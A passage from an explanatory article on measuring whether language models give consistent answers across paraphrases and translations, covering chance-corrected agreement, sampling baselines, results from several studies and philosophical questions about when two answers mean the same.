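Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two unrelated sets of answers would reach if each label were equally common in them:

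$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For the first model, $p_e = 0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so $\kappa = 0.02/0.18 \approx 0.11$. For the second, $p_e = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, so $\kappa = 0.34/0.5 = 0.68$.

Correcting for chance can change which model looks more consistent. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Faghih and colleagues compared each model's mark on the original wording (correct, incorrect or not attempted) with its most common mark across the paraphrases. The two marks matched on 98.2% of the questions for Qwen-2.5 7B, a small open model, and on 86.1% for GPT-4.1. But Qwen-2.5 7B didn't attempt 97.1% of the original questions and got 0.4% right. If we treat the two sets of marks as two runs, kappa is about 0.63 for Qwen-2.5 7B and 0.76 for GPT-4.1.

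If the right answer to 90% of the questions is "yes", a good model should say "yes" about 90% of the time, and a few slips will then lower kappa sharply. Kappa also doesn't remove the agreement that comes from being right, so a very accurate model gets a high kappa on a balanced test. For open questions with many possible answers, $p_e$ is usually close to zero, so kappa hardly differs from the plain score. Kappa is most useful for tasks with few labels, and easiest to interpret if the tester also reports how often the model used each label.

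### The same-sense baseline

The same-sense baseline measures how much disagreement comes from random sampling. A tester asks the model the identical question twice and applies the same consistency function to the two answers. If a model's answers agree on 89% of identical questions and 62% of reworded ones, sampling alone can't easily explain the lower figure.

Ohmer and colleagues measured the baseline on the English questions only. It is better to measure it in both senses, because the model may be less certain in the second. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives answer $k$ to a question in the first sense, and $q_k$ the probability in the second. Two runs in the first sense agree with probability $\sum p_k^2$, two runs in the second with probability $\sum q_k^2$, and one run in each with probability $\sum p_k q_k$. These are related by

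$$\frac{\sum p_k^2 + \sum q_k^2}{2} - \sum p_k q_k = \frac{1}{2}\sum (p_k - q_k)^2$$

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the expected agreement across senses is never higher than the average of the two baselines. It equals that average only if the model gives each answer the same probability in both senses.

For example, suppose a model says "yes" with probability 0.9 in English and 0.6 in German. Two independent answers agree with probability 0.82 if both are in English, 0.52 if both are in German, and 0.58 if there is one in each language. Translation seems to lower agreement by 24 points if the baseline is English alone, but by only 9 if it is the average of the two same-language figures, 0.67. The other 15 points come from the greater randomness of the German answers, which measuring agreement within German would have shown.

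The baseline also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable answer even more likely. If a model gives "yes" a 70% probability and "no" 30% at a temperature of 1, it will give the same answer twice 58% of the time. At 0.2, the value in the 2024 study, it will do so 97% of the time. The baseline can therefore be near 100% even when the two answers were fairly close in probability at a temperature of 1, and a small change of wording can then reverse which one is more likely. The model's answer still depends on form in that case, but the dependence is milder than if the model strongly favoured one answer in English and another in German.

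At a temperature of 0, the model always picks its most probable next word, so the baseline should be 100%. Faghih and colleagues used this deterministic decoding so that differences would come from the wording. Models that run on a company's servers can still vary a little at this setting, so repeating a run is still a useful check.

### The GPT-3.5 experiments

In their 2023 study, Ohmer and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on PAWS and XNLI in English, German and Chinese. The 2024 study used a version of the model released three months later. It added COPA and Belebele, as well as the simple factual questions. It compared the original English with an English paraphrase and with German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish translations. Both studies used label maps for the benchmarks.

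The 2024 baseline was between 95.2% and 97.1% on the four benchmarks. Across the other senses, consistency ranged from 67.9% to 82.4% on PAWS, 51.2% to 82.8% on XNLI, 85.2% to 91.0% on COPA, and 83.3% to 85.8% on Belebele. All of these scores were below both the baseline and the upper limit set by accuracy.

Among the simple factual questions, the 117 about Olympic downhill medallists lost the most consistency when paraphrased in English. The original question began "Who won the [medal] medal", and the paraphrase began "Please provide the name of the athlete who won the [medal] medal". GPT-3.5's answers agreed on 88.9% of the questions when the wording was identical and on 61.5% after the paraphrase. In almost all of the disagreements, the model named different athletes. For the women's bronze medal in 1988, for example, it named Brigitte Oertli in reply to the original and Karin Dedler in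 reply to the paraphrase.

With 117 questions, the 61.5% consistency score has a margin of error of about nine points, so the sampling of questions is unlikely to explain the 27-point gap from the 88.9% baseline. The accuracies, 37.6% and 31.6%, would have allowed a consistency of up to 94%. Ohmer and colleagues also considered whether the model was guessing when it lacked the answer. If it had been choosing evenly among many athletes, two identical runs would have agreed on little more than the 37.6% of questions it got right. The baseline shows that it usually favored a particular wrong answer, although the low temperature makes that preference look stronger than it was.

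#### Changing only the instruction or only the input

A benchmark question consists of an instruction, such as "Do the following two sentences have the same meaning?", and an input, here the two sentences. Ohmer and colleagues also translated each part separately. If the model's answers change when only the instruction is in German, it may be interpreting the task differently. If they change when only the sentences are in German, it may be carrying out the same task differently.

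| GPT-3.5, English and German (2024) | Same input twice | Both parts translated | Only instruction translated | Only input translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 95.2% | 74.7% | 77.8% | 81.1% |
| XNLI | 96.0% | 51.2% | 57.9% | 88.5% |
| COPA | 96.8% | 88.8% | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Belebele | 97.1% | 84.7% | 94.1% | 84.7% |

On XNLI, most of the inconsistency came from the instruction, which has to explain what it means for one sentence to entail another. On COPA and Belebele, which have simpler instructions, it came mainly from the input.

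The XNLI result may depend heavily on the instruction. In 2023, when the model had to choose between "A", "B" and "C", translating only the instruction into German gave a consistency of 81% and translating only the input gave 76%, the reverse of the 2024 order. English accuracy also fell from 71% in the 2023 study to 43.7% in the 2024 study. The instruction and the model version both changed between the studies, so it isn't clear which caused the difference. The 2024 scores also vary widely between languages. GPT-3.5's consistency with English was 57.5% in Italian, the language in which it was most accurate on XNLI, and 82.8% in Swedish, where its accuracy was nine points lower.

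Poor translations don't seem to explain most of the inconsistency. When Ohmer and colleagues kept only the items whose translations ranked best on an automatic quality measure, the scores changed by −2.7 to 2.0 points. Replacing the model's translations of the input with the benchmarks' own versions lowered consistency in six of seven comparisons, by up to 5.2 points.

### Are shared errors better evidence?

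Giving the same wrong answer in two languages seems to be better evidence that a model uses one underlying representation than giving the same right answer, which it may have learned separately in each language. Ohmer and colleagues therefore calculated consistency separately for questions the model got right in the original language and questions it got wrong.

| GPT-3.5 (2023) | Consistency when English answer is right | Consistency when English answer is wrong |
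|---|---|---|
| PAWS, same English input twice | 99% | 98% |
| PAWS, English and German | 89% | 67% |
| PAWS, English and Chinese | 78% | 71% |
| XNLI, same English input twice | 99% | 96% |
| XNLI, English and German | 77% | 66% |
| XNLI, English and Chinese | 71% | 57% |

The baselines show that the model's errors were systematic rather than random. Consistency fell more for wrong answers than for right ones, and Ohmer and colleagues took this as a sign of separate learning.

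However, much of this gap follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right in each language but answers ten of them differently. Since the totals are equal, five questions must change from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. That leaves 75 of the 80 right answers unchanged (94%), but only 15 of the 20 wrong ones (75%). However the model learned its answers, the gap appears whenever the two accuracies are equal and above 50%, unless the model is perfectly consistent. On a two-class task, $a$, $b$ and $C$ determine both percentages, so splitting the score by correctness adds no evidence.

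The 2024 study found that GPT-3.5 was more consistent on right answers even where accuracy was below 50%, including on the downhill questions. This result means more than the same result at higher accuracy, because the gap in consistency is not inevitable below 50%. Open questions can still produce a gap in another way, though, because two wrong answers to the same question can differ.

It is better to compare the shared errors with the number we would expect if errors in the two languages were independent. GPT-3.5 was 76% accurate on the German version of PAWS, so if its errors were independent, it would be wrong in German on 24% of the questions it got wrong in English. The actual figure was 67%. For Chinese, where its accuracy was 66%, the expected figure was 34% and the actual one was 71%, so the errors were clearly related in both cases.

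A model's answers in different languages could be related without a shared understanding of the sentences. PAWS pairs have nearly the same words, which may lead a model to answer "yes" in any language, and some items are harder than others. Because there are only two labels, two wrong answers to the same question must also match.

XNLI has three labels, so two wrong answers can differ. From the published percentages, we can estimate that GPT-3.5 was wrong in both English and German on about 24% of the items, and gave the same wrong label in both languages on roughly four in five of those. If it had picked at random between the two wrong labels each time, its answers would have matched on about half of them. But a general preference for one label, such as "neutral", could also raise the match rate well above half.

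A shared error is stronger evidence when the answer is specific and unusual. If a model twice gives the same wrong birth year for an obscure writer, coincidence is unlikely. A shared wrong city may be weaker evidence. GPT-3.5 sometimes replaced a company's small home town with a large city nearby, naming Issaquah in one answer and Seattle in another. A model that had learned to do this separately in each language would often give the same wrong city twice. The training data can also contain the same mistake in many languages, especially if it is a popular misconception.

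Qi and colleagues avoid this last problem in their editing experiment because they planted the mistake themselves, in English only. It still carried over to some of the other languages.

Ohmer and colleagues found further evidence that a model's knowledge depends on the language of the prompt. GPT-3.5 was almost four points more accurate on questions about Dutch writers when asked in Dutch than on average across the prompt languages. In nine of ten comparisons, which covered writers and companies in five languages, the model did relatively better when the language matched the country. This test uses accuracy, so it avoids the problems of splitting consistency by correctness.

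### Agreement in answer and agreement in correctness

On the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues compare marks, so two different wrong names count as agreement because both are incorrect. Their two main measures show different things:

- The mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the mark on the original wording differs from the most common mark across the paraphrases. It shows how often a test with one wording gives an untypical result.
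- The disagreement rate, which they call the non-determinism rate, is the share of paraphrase sets with at least two different marks. One deviating mark is enough.

| GPT-4.1 | Mismatch rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 4.9% | 7.7% |

Two answers can mismatch even when neither is right. Qwen-3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 23.1% on TruthfulQA, although its accuracy was 16.9% both on the original wording and by majority. It lost the right answer on about 5.7% of the questions and gained it on another 5.7%. The remaining 11.7% must be changes between "incorrect" and "not attempted". A user may still care about those changes, since a false answer can do more harm than an admission of ignorance.

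For the mathematics questions, Faghih and colleagues compared the values of the answers as well as their marks. They calculated the probability that two randomly drawn paraphrases would produce different marks, then the probability that they would produce different values.

| MATH-500 | Different marks | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.12 |
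| GPT-4.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Comparing marks instead of answers makes weak models look more consistent than they are, because two different wrong answers get the same mark. This hid about three quarters of the disagreement for LLaMA-3 8B, which answered only 30% of the original questions correctly. For GPT-4.1, which made few mistakes, the two measures differ by only 0.02.

It can even reverse the result of splitting by correctness. On SimpleQA, 12 models got at least one original question right. For ten of them, the marks varied more often across paraphrases when the original answer was right than when it was not. For GPT-4o, the rates were 60.4% and 40.8%. This seems to contradict the finding that models are more consistent on right answers. But on a test this hard, most rewordings of a failed question fail as well, and the marks treat all the different wrong answers as one. (These rates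 come from a breakdown whose totals are higher than the study's main disagreement rates, so they are only safe to compare with each other.)

### Combining several paraphrases

Two wordings of a question give one pair of answers to compare, but five wordings give ten pairs, and the score depends on how the tester combines the answers. If four wordings produce answer A and one produces answer B, the four A's form six matching pairs, so all-pairs agreement is 6/10, or 0.6. The majority answer's share is 4/5, or 0.8. A test that requires all five answers to match gives 0.

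| Five answers | All-pairs agreement | Majority share | All the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A A A A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A A A A B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A A A B B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A A A B C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A B C D E | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The choice of consistency score can change which of two models looks better. For example, one model might give four A's and one B on every question, while another gives five identical answers on 60% of the questions and five different answers on the rest. Both have an all-pairs agreement of 0.6. The first has the higher majority share, 0.8 against 0.68, but the second has the higher all-same rate, 0.6 against 0.

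All-pairs agreement is the chance that two users who word the question differently get the same answer, if every wording is equally likely. The majority share is useful for a system that asks several times and returns the most common answer. The all-same rate suits requirements that allow no exceptions, such as refusing a dangerous request in every wording.

Comparing each paraphrase only with the original gives another result, which depends on the original's answer. If the original wording produced one of the four A's, three of the four comparisons match, but if it produced the B, none do. Faghih and colleagues' pairwise measure differs slightly from the all-pairs formula because it can draw the same paraphrase twice. In the example, it gives a disagreement of $1 - (0.8^2 + 0.2^2) = 0.32$, while the ten distinct pairs give 0.4.

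The all-same rate also falls as the number of paraphrases grows. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of deviating, about 23% of sets with five paraphrases will contain a deviation, and about 40% of sets with ten, so disagreement rates can't be compared between tests that use different numbers of paraphrases. The expected value of all-pairs agreement stays the same as paraphrases are added, if the new ones are similar to the old ones.

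The number of wordings has a similar effect on two accuracy measures in the study. GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the original TruthfulQA questions correctly, but it was right on at least one wording for 85.7% of the questions and on every wording for 58.5%. Faghih and colleagues treat the 85.7% as an estimate of the knowledge the model contains but can't always retrieve, arguing that a model is unlikely to give the right answer by luck when thousands of answers are possible. That argument is persuasive when a model could name any of thousands of cities, but a model whose answers vary between two plausible cities will often name the right one at least once in several attempts.

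### Newer models

The GPT-3.5 results come from a 2023 model, and the 2026 study repeats them only in part, covering English paraphrases but not translations. The mismatch rate on TruthfulQA was 16.5% for GPT-3.5 and 9.1% for GPT-4.1, and on GSM8K it was 12.7% for GPT-3.5 and 3.1% for GPT-4.1. In the Swiss referendum study described earlier, GPT-5.4 almost always gave the same answer in all four languages, which suggests some newer models are much more consistent across languages, at least on that task.

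As models improve, small flaws in a test account for a larger share of the remaining inconsistency. On GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted as equivalent to the original. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.35%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at about 13%. Some of the stronger models' apparent inconsistency may therefore have come from paraphrases that changed the question.

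Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 3 with and without reasoning before the answer, and found that reasoning improved accuracy and consistency on average, but not in every case. For the 8B model, it cut the mismatch rate on TruthfulQA from 15.7% to 8.0%. On SimpleQA, the rate rose from 16.3% to 20.2% for the 8B model, and also rose for three of the other five sizes. The comparison isn't exact, because fewer questions had usable results with reasoning. Reasoning may help more when a model can work out the answer from the question than when it has to recall a fact it doesn't reliably remember.

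Accuracy and consistency can also rank models differently. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 19.8% of the original questions right and GPT-4.1-mini got 15.7%, but their mismatch rates were 19.1% and 6.9%. GPT-4.1-mini's marks were more consistent partly because it attempted nearly every question and got most of them wrong.

In *MuBench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended 12 English benchmarks to 61 languages, using GPT-4o to translate them. If they removed a question in one language, they removed it in all of them, so every language has the same questions. They propose Multilingual Consistency as a measure to complement accuracy. On a test of factual recall, GPT-4o's accuracy was 66.9% overall and 73.8% in English. In a language with the overall accuracy, GPT-4o's answers could match its English answers on anywhere from 41% to 93% of the questions.

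Han and colleagues suggest using accuracy and consistency together to find out why a model does badly in some languages. Low accuracy with high consistency would suggest that the model lacks the knowledge in every language. Good accuracy in English with low consistency would suggest that the knowledge doesn't carry over to other languages. They also trained six small models on English and Chinese with different amounts of parallel text, meaning the same content in both languages. Parallel text improved both accuracy and consistency, particularly when one language dominated the training data. The rise in consistency could come partly from the rise in accuracy, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the two languages share more knowledge.

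## What it takes for two free-text answers to mean the same

The calculations so far take for granted that someone can tell whether two answers agree. With "yes" and "ja" that is easy. But a model that answers in its own words may write "in 1987" the first time and "in March 1987" the second, and two careful readers could disagree about whether it has given the same answer twice. They may simply be using different standards, of which there are four main candidates:

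- Same reference: the two answers pick out the same thing, such as one city, one date or one number.
- Same truth conditions: if we expand each answer into a full statement, the two statements are true in exactly the same circumstances.
- Same answer to the question: both answers give the person who asked the same piece of the information they asked for.
- Similar content: the answers have much of their wording or subject matter in common. Similarity comes in degrees, so the tester also has to choose a cut-off.

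The second standard is easier to test when restated in terms of entailment. A statement $s$ entails a statement $s^*$ if there is no possible situation in which $s$ is true and $s^*$ is false. Two statements have the same truth conditions exactly when each entails the other, which is called mutual entailment.

Similar content is a poor standard for consistency, because a small difference in wording can change the answer completely. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) give an example from computer science in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. The question is how two classes of problems, NP and co-NP, are believed to be related. The correct answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP", but the wrong answer "P is not equal to NP" scores 0.84 against it on a common measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. "Secondary school" and "secondary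 school teachers" score only 0.8, although they are the same answer to "What types of teachers are retiring the most?" No cut-off on this scale can accept the second pair and reject the first. Measures that compare meaning have a similar weakness. Raj and colleagues point out that two outputs can be semantically similar and still inconsistent.

### The standards applied to examples

The other three standards often agree, but not always. The second column of the table below compares full statements built from the question in the third column.

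| Two answers | Entailment | Same answer to | Different answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| five / 5 times | Both ways | How many times did Björn Borg win Wimbledon? | By how many dollars did the price rise? |
| in 1987 / in March 1987 | Only from "March 1987" to "1987" | In what year did the shop open? | In what month did the shop open? |
| bad / disastrous financial situation | Only from "disastrous" to "bad" | Is the firm in financial trouble? | How serious is the trouble? |
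| Paris / the capital of France | Both ways, if we assume that Paris is the capital | Where does she live? | What is the capital of France? |
| Poland / the early Polish state | Both ways, if we know the period | Which state ruled Silesia after Bohemia? | Which state governs most of Silesia today? |

Ohmer and colleagues use "5", "5 times" and "five" to show that different strings can be consistent. All three give the same number when they answer the question about Borg. But when they answer the question about the price, "5" means a rise of five dollars, while "5 times" suggests that the price is now five times as high.

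Two answers can refer to the same thing and still differ by the other standards. "Paris" and "the capital of France" name the same city, so they are the same answer to a question about where someone lives. But as a reply to "What is the capital of France?", "the capital of France" names the right city and gives the reader no information, just as Frege noted that "a = a" is uninformative.

Strictly speaking, "She lives in Paris" doesn't entail "She lives in the capital of France", since France could move its capital. We accept the entailment because we add the well-known fact that Paris is the capital. But a tester who allows background knowledge needs to limit it. If the tester allows every fact, any true statement entails every other true statement, and "Helium has the atomic number 2" would entail that Schiller was born in 1759.

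In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list the possible readings of an ambiguous question and answer each one. They used a language model to compare answers because word overlap would give "Poland" and "the early Polish state" a score of 0, though they describe the two as identical in meaning. The two phrases are the same answer to their question, which is about the medieval rulers of Silesia. But the phrases differ in meaning, because swapping one for the other can make a true sentence false. For example, "Poland joined the European Union in 2004" becomes false if "the early Polish state" replaces "Poland".

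#### Refusals and hedges

"I can't help with that" has no referent and makes no claim about the question, so it neither entails nor contradicts "Paris". "I don't know" makes a claim only about the model. A refusal therefore doesn't match an answer under the first three standards, even though the model hasn't contradicted itself. As with label maps, refusals are best recorded separately.

A hedge changes how strongly the model commits to an answer, but not what the answer refers to. "Canberra" and "probably Canberra" name the same city, so a test of factual knowledge can reasonably count them as the same answer. But if a patient asks whether a medicine is safe during pregnancy, "It is safe" and "It is probably safe" could lead to different decisions. The patient also wants to know the degree of confidence, so a consistency function that ignores it would miss an important inconsistency.

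### Making the question part of the rule

As the table shows, comparing the answers alone isn't enough for free text. A function for "same answer to the question" also needs the question as input, so it has the form $f(q, r, r^*)$.

Bulian and colleagues give the most careful definition of this standard. They wanted to mark answers to SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages, where a program usually compares a model's answer with one or more reference answers written by people. Let $q$ be the question, $c$ the passage, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ two answers. Then $a_2$ is a good answer in place of $a_1$ if it meets two conditions, both judged in the light of $q$ and $c$:

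1. $a_2$ contains at least all the relevant information in $a_1$.
2. $a_2$ doesn't add misleading information or an excessive amount of superfluous information.

Both conditions depend on the question because it determines what is relevant. If the question asks about types of teachers, "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" mean the same, since the word "teachers" adds nothing. They would be different answers if the question were about schools.

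Sometimes whether two answers match also depends on the passage. When asked who Tesla thought would run the world of the future, a model answered "Queen Bees", while the reference answer was "women". The two match only because the passage uses queen bees as a metaphor for women. Such cases are rare. Of the 100 random examples the researchers inspected, only two or three needed a close look at the passage.

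The date can also be part of the context. "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are the same answer to "When were the last Olympics?" only in June 2022. In a consistency test that takes several weeks, a model may answer "4 months ago" in June and again in July. Exact match then returns 1, although the answers refer to different months.

#### Why the definition has a direction

The definition is asymmetric, meaning that $a_2$ can be a good answer in place of $a_1$ even when the reverse isn't true. For example, when the question was what acquired condition results in immunodeficiency in humans, the reference answer was "HIV/AIDS", and human raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication", which adds a relevant cause. If the longer answer were the reference, the shorter one would leave that cause out and fail the first condition.

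This makes sense for marking, because a model shouldn't lose credit for improving on the reference. In a consistency test, neither answer is the reference, so the tester has to decide what to do when only one direction holds. Let $g(r, r^*)$ be 1 if $r^*$ is a good answer in place of $r$, and 0 otherwise. There are three simple options:

| Rule | Formula | Score for the HIV/AIDS pair |
|---|---|---|
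| Both directions must hold | $g(r, r^*) \times g(r^*, r)$ | 0 |
| One direction is enough | $\max[g(r, r^*),\, g(r^*, r)]$ | 1 |
| Average of the two directions | $\frac{1}{2}[g(r, r^*) + g(r^*, r)]$ | 0.5 |

Requiring both directions is the safest choice if the information that one answer leaves out would matter to a user. If one direction is enough, a model can drop a relevant cause in German and still count as perfectly consistent. That rule can also reward invented details. A model that doesn't know when a shop opened might write "in 1987" in one language and "in March 1987" in the other, and the invented month would look like an improvement.

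#### Can people apply it?

To collect human judgements, Bulian and colleagues showed raters the question, the passage and both answers. The raters first decided whether the second answer was completely different from the first. If it wasn't, they decided whether it would give someone asking the question at least the same information, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. If it didn't, they then marked whether the problem was an omission or an addition. An earlier version of the task asked whether the second answer could be used in place of the first, but raters were often confused about the details. The researchers also left the word "equivalence" out of the task because raters might have interpreted it differently.

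The raters accepted 55% of the pairs that weren't exact matches, all of which a string comparison would have rejected. When two people rated the same pair, they agreed 92% of the time, so people can apply the standard quite reliably to short English answers taken from a passage. Long answers would probably be harder to judge. Bulian and colleagues warn that translation alone may not be enough to establish that answers in two languages are equivalent.

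#### Questions with more than one reading

Whether two responses give the "same answer to the question" depends on everyone understanding the question in the same way. In Saparina and Lapata's Silesia example, the user first asks when Bohemia ruled there, then asks, "What other state ruled it?" The passage supports three answers: Greater Moravia, which came before Bohemia; the early Polish state, which came after it; and the Holy Roman Empire, which ruled in the 14th century. A model that names Greater Moravia in English and the Holy Roman Empire in German has given different answers, but both are true.

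Some questions are also unclear about how much detail they require. Another of the examples asks what some pupils were reading, and the answer could be "novels" or the title of a particular book. "When did the shop open?" has the same problem, since it doesn't say whether the year is enough. The easiest solution is to write a more precise question, such as "In what year did the shop open?" The function can then extract the year from each answer and compare the two years:

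$$f(q, r, r^*) = \mathbb{1}[v_q(r) = v_q(r^*)]$$

Here $v_q(r)$ is the value that answer $r$ gives for question $q$. This works like a label map, except that the tester doesn't have to list the possible values in advance. "In 1987" and "in March 1987" both give the value 1987, so $f = 1$.

### Between agreement and contradiction

Answers that don't mean the same needn't contradict each other, as the example of Greece's neighbours showed. Four pairs of answers to "When did the shop open?" show the possible relations:

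| First answer | Second answer | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| in March 1987 | in the third month of 1987 | Each entails the other |
| in 1987 | in March 1987 | Only the second entails the first |
| in 1987 | in March | Neither entails the other, but both can be true |
| in March 1987 | in May 1987 | They contradict each other |

A function that returns only 1 or 0 has to classify each pair in this table as consistent or inconsistent. Only the first pair counts as consistent if the function requires mutual entailment, but the first three do if it requires only that the answers don't contradict each other.

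A consistency score can depend heavily on whether the tester requires entailment or only rules out contradiction. Raj and colleagues used an automatic classifier to test separately for each among answers to paraphrased TruthfulQA questions. When GPT-3 always chose the most probable next word, the classifier found entailment in 42.5% of comparisons and contradiction in 11.3%. In the other 46% or so, one answer neither followed from the other nor contradicted it. The same answers are therefore 42.5% consistent if the tester requires entailment and 88.7% consistent if the tester only rules out contradiction.

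It can also change which model looks better:

| Model (2022) | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| OPT-350M | 18.0% | 23.1% |

The smaller of these two open models had more entailment but also more contradiction. The differences are modest and the classifier makes mistakes, so this isn't strong evidence about the models themselves. But it does show that low entailment and high contradiction are different problems, since a model that gives vague or unrelated answers will score badly on entailment without often contradicting itself.

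A three-way function returns "same", "contradictory" or "neither", which separates contradictions from other differences in meaning. A contradiction is usually more serious for a user, because at least one of the answers must be false. Answers labelled "neither" may simply mention different facts.

#### Degrees of sameness

A graded function returns a score between 0 and 1. Ohmer and colleagues suggest that pairs such as "disastrous financial situation" and "bad financial situation" may need a graded function because the answers partly overlap.

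A score is easiest to interpret when the answers contain items that can be counted. Suppose we ask a model twice which countries border Greece. It first lists Albania, Bulgaria and Turkey, then Albania, Bulgaria and North Macedonia. Two of the four countries named appear in both lists, so a score of 0.5 has a clear meaning.

"Disastrous" and "bad" contain nothing comparable to count. A tester could ask people to rate the severity of each phrase from 1 to 5 and score the distance between the ratings, but the result would depend on the scale. Averaging entailment over the two directions would give this pair 0.5, but it would give the same score to "imperfect" and "disastrous", which are much further apart in meaning.

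A score with decimals can also look more precise than it is. When Bulian and colleagues compared word-overlap scores with human ratings, they found a similar ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent answers across the scores above zero. Yet a score of 0.6, they point out, seems to mean "twice as correct" as 0.3.

Averaging also gives the same score, 0.5, to a model whose answers half match on every question and to one whose answers match perfectly on half the questions and contradict each other on the rest. The second model may be much more dangerous as a source of medical advice. Reporting how many pairs of answers match, partly match or contradict each other distinguishes the two models.

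### When answers can be sorted into groups

With more than two answers to a question, a tester may want to sort them into groups that mean the same, for example to find the most common answer. This works only if the consistency function is an equivalence relation, which requires three properties:

- Reflexivity: every answer matches itself, so $f(a, a) = 1$.
- Symmetry: the order doesn't matter, so $f(a, b) = f(b, a)$.
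- Transitivity: if $a$ matches $b$ and $b$ matches $c$, then $a$ matches $c$.

If all three properties hold, every answer belongs to exactly one group, and two answers match if and only if they are in the same group. Exact match and a single label map have all three properties because they test whether two strings or two labels are equal. Mutual entailment has them too. If $a$ entails $b$ and $b$ entails $c$, then $a$ entails $c$, and the same holds in the other direction.

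The definition by Bulian and colleagues isn't symmetric, so testers can't use it to group answers without first combining the two directions. The criterion "the answers don't contradict each other" is symmetric but not transitive. For example, "in March 1987" and "in May 1987" contradict each other, but "in 1987" is compatible with both, so it would fit into either group.

#### Numbers within a margin

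Tolerances cause the same problem. Suppose a tester accepts two estimates as the same if they differ by no more than 5. Then 100 matches 104, and 104 matches 108, but 100 and 108 differ by 8 and don't match. What happens next depends on how the program forms the groups:

| Method | Groups | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every answer with 100 | {100, 104} and {108} | 2 of 3 |
| Compare every answer with 104 | {100, 104, 108} | 3 of 3 |
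| Join answers linked by a chain of matches | {100, 104, 108} | 3 of 3 |

Each case uses the same set of answers from the model, but the largest group contains either 67% or 100% of them. If the program compares the other answers with the first one it receives, shuffling the answers can change the score. Chains can also become very long. With the estimates 100, 104, 108 and so on up to 200, each number matches its neighbours, so the third method would put 100 and 200 in the same group.

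Rounding restores transitivity because two numbers match exactly when they round to the same value. If the tester rounds to the nearest ten, 96 and 104 match because both become 100. But the boundaries are arbitrary, so 104 and 106 don't match even though they are closer together, because they become 100 and 110. Like a tolerance, a cut-off on a similarity score isn't transitive, since a series of small changes can add up to a large one.

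Transitivity matters only when a test compares more than two answers per question. If the function isn't transitive, all-pairs agreement is a safer summary than the majority share and other measures based on groups, which need an equivalence relation. In the example, two of the three pairs match, so all-pairs agreement is 67% regardless of the answers' order.

Transitivity can also help to find errors. If the standard is mutual entailment and a judge matches $a$ with $b$ and $b$ with $c$ but not $a$ with $c$, at least one of the three verdicts is wrong. If the standard is a tolerance, all three may be correct.

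### Quine's objection

Everything so far assumes that there is a fact about whether two sentences mean the same. The philosopher W. V. Quine disputed this in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist studying an unknown language, whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "gavagai" could also mean an undetached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Asking the speakers whether this is the same gavagai as before wouldn't settle the matter, because the linguist must also translate "the same" and can adjust that translation to fit any of the three meanings.

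Quine claimed that several incompatible translations can fit everything the speakers of a language say and do, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. He thought this applied even to two speakers of the same language, so the objection covers paraphrases as well as translations. If he is right, two answers have no unique meaning to share, and a consistency function can only test whether they match under a chosen translation.

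Ohmer and colleagues give the basis for a reply in explaining why they started with simple factual questions. They argue that the meaning of a factual statement reduces to its truth value, which makes it easier to keep stable across wordings and languages than the meaning of an expression of sentiment. "There is a rabbit" and "There is an undetached rabbit part" are true on the same occasions, so a tester who needs only that kind of agreement doesn't have to decide which translation is right.

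However, comparing only truth values is too weak a test for open questions because, like comparing marks, it treats all wrong answers as the same. Two answers to an open question must have the same referent to count as the same.

Although the "gavagai" example is about what words refer to, it doesn't bring the objection back, because the competing translations differ in ways that don't matter to the question. Even if someone interpreted "München" as a brief stage in the history of Munich instead of the city itself, it would still match "Munich" and not "Hamburg", which is all a consistency test requires.

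The reply is weaker against another part of Quine's thesis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* distinguishes his argument "from below", about reference, from his argument "from above", about translation more generally. Quine also claimed that two acceptable translations could differ in what a whole sentence conveys. If they could differ even in truth value, requiring only the same truth value wouldn't help.

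Realistic examples of such indeterminacy are hard to find for short factual answers in well-studied languages. In *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, Nick Bostrom argues that indeterminacy is in one sense a matter of degree, and that the degree is probably not very high. If so, it probably explains little of the disagreement in a test about capitals and birth years.

#### Where the reply stops working

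The reply works only when both answers can share a truth value or a referent. It fails when the choice of words is itself part of the answer. If a model calls a film "moving" in English and "rührend" in German, the German word may mean "touching" or suggest that the film is a little sentimental. A tester can't point to anything outside the two languages to settle whether the descriptions match. The same is true of tone, politeness and much advice.

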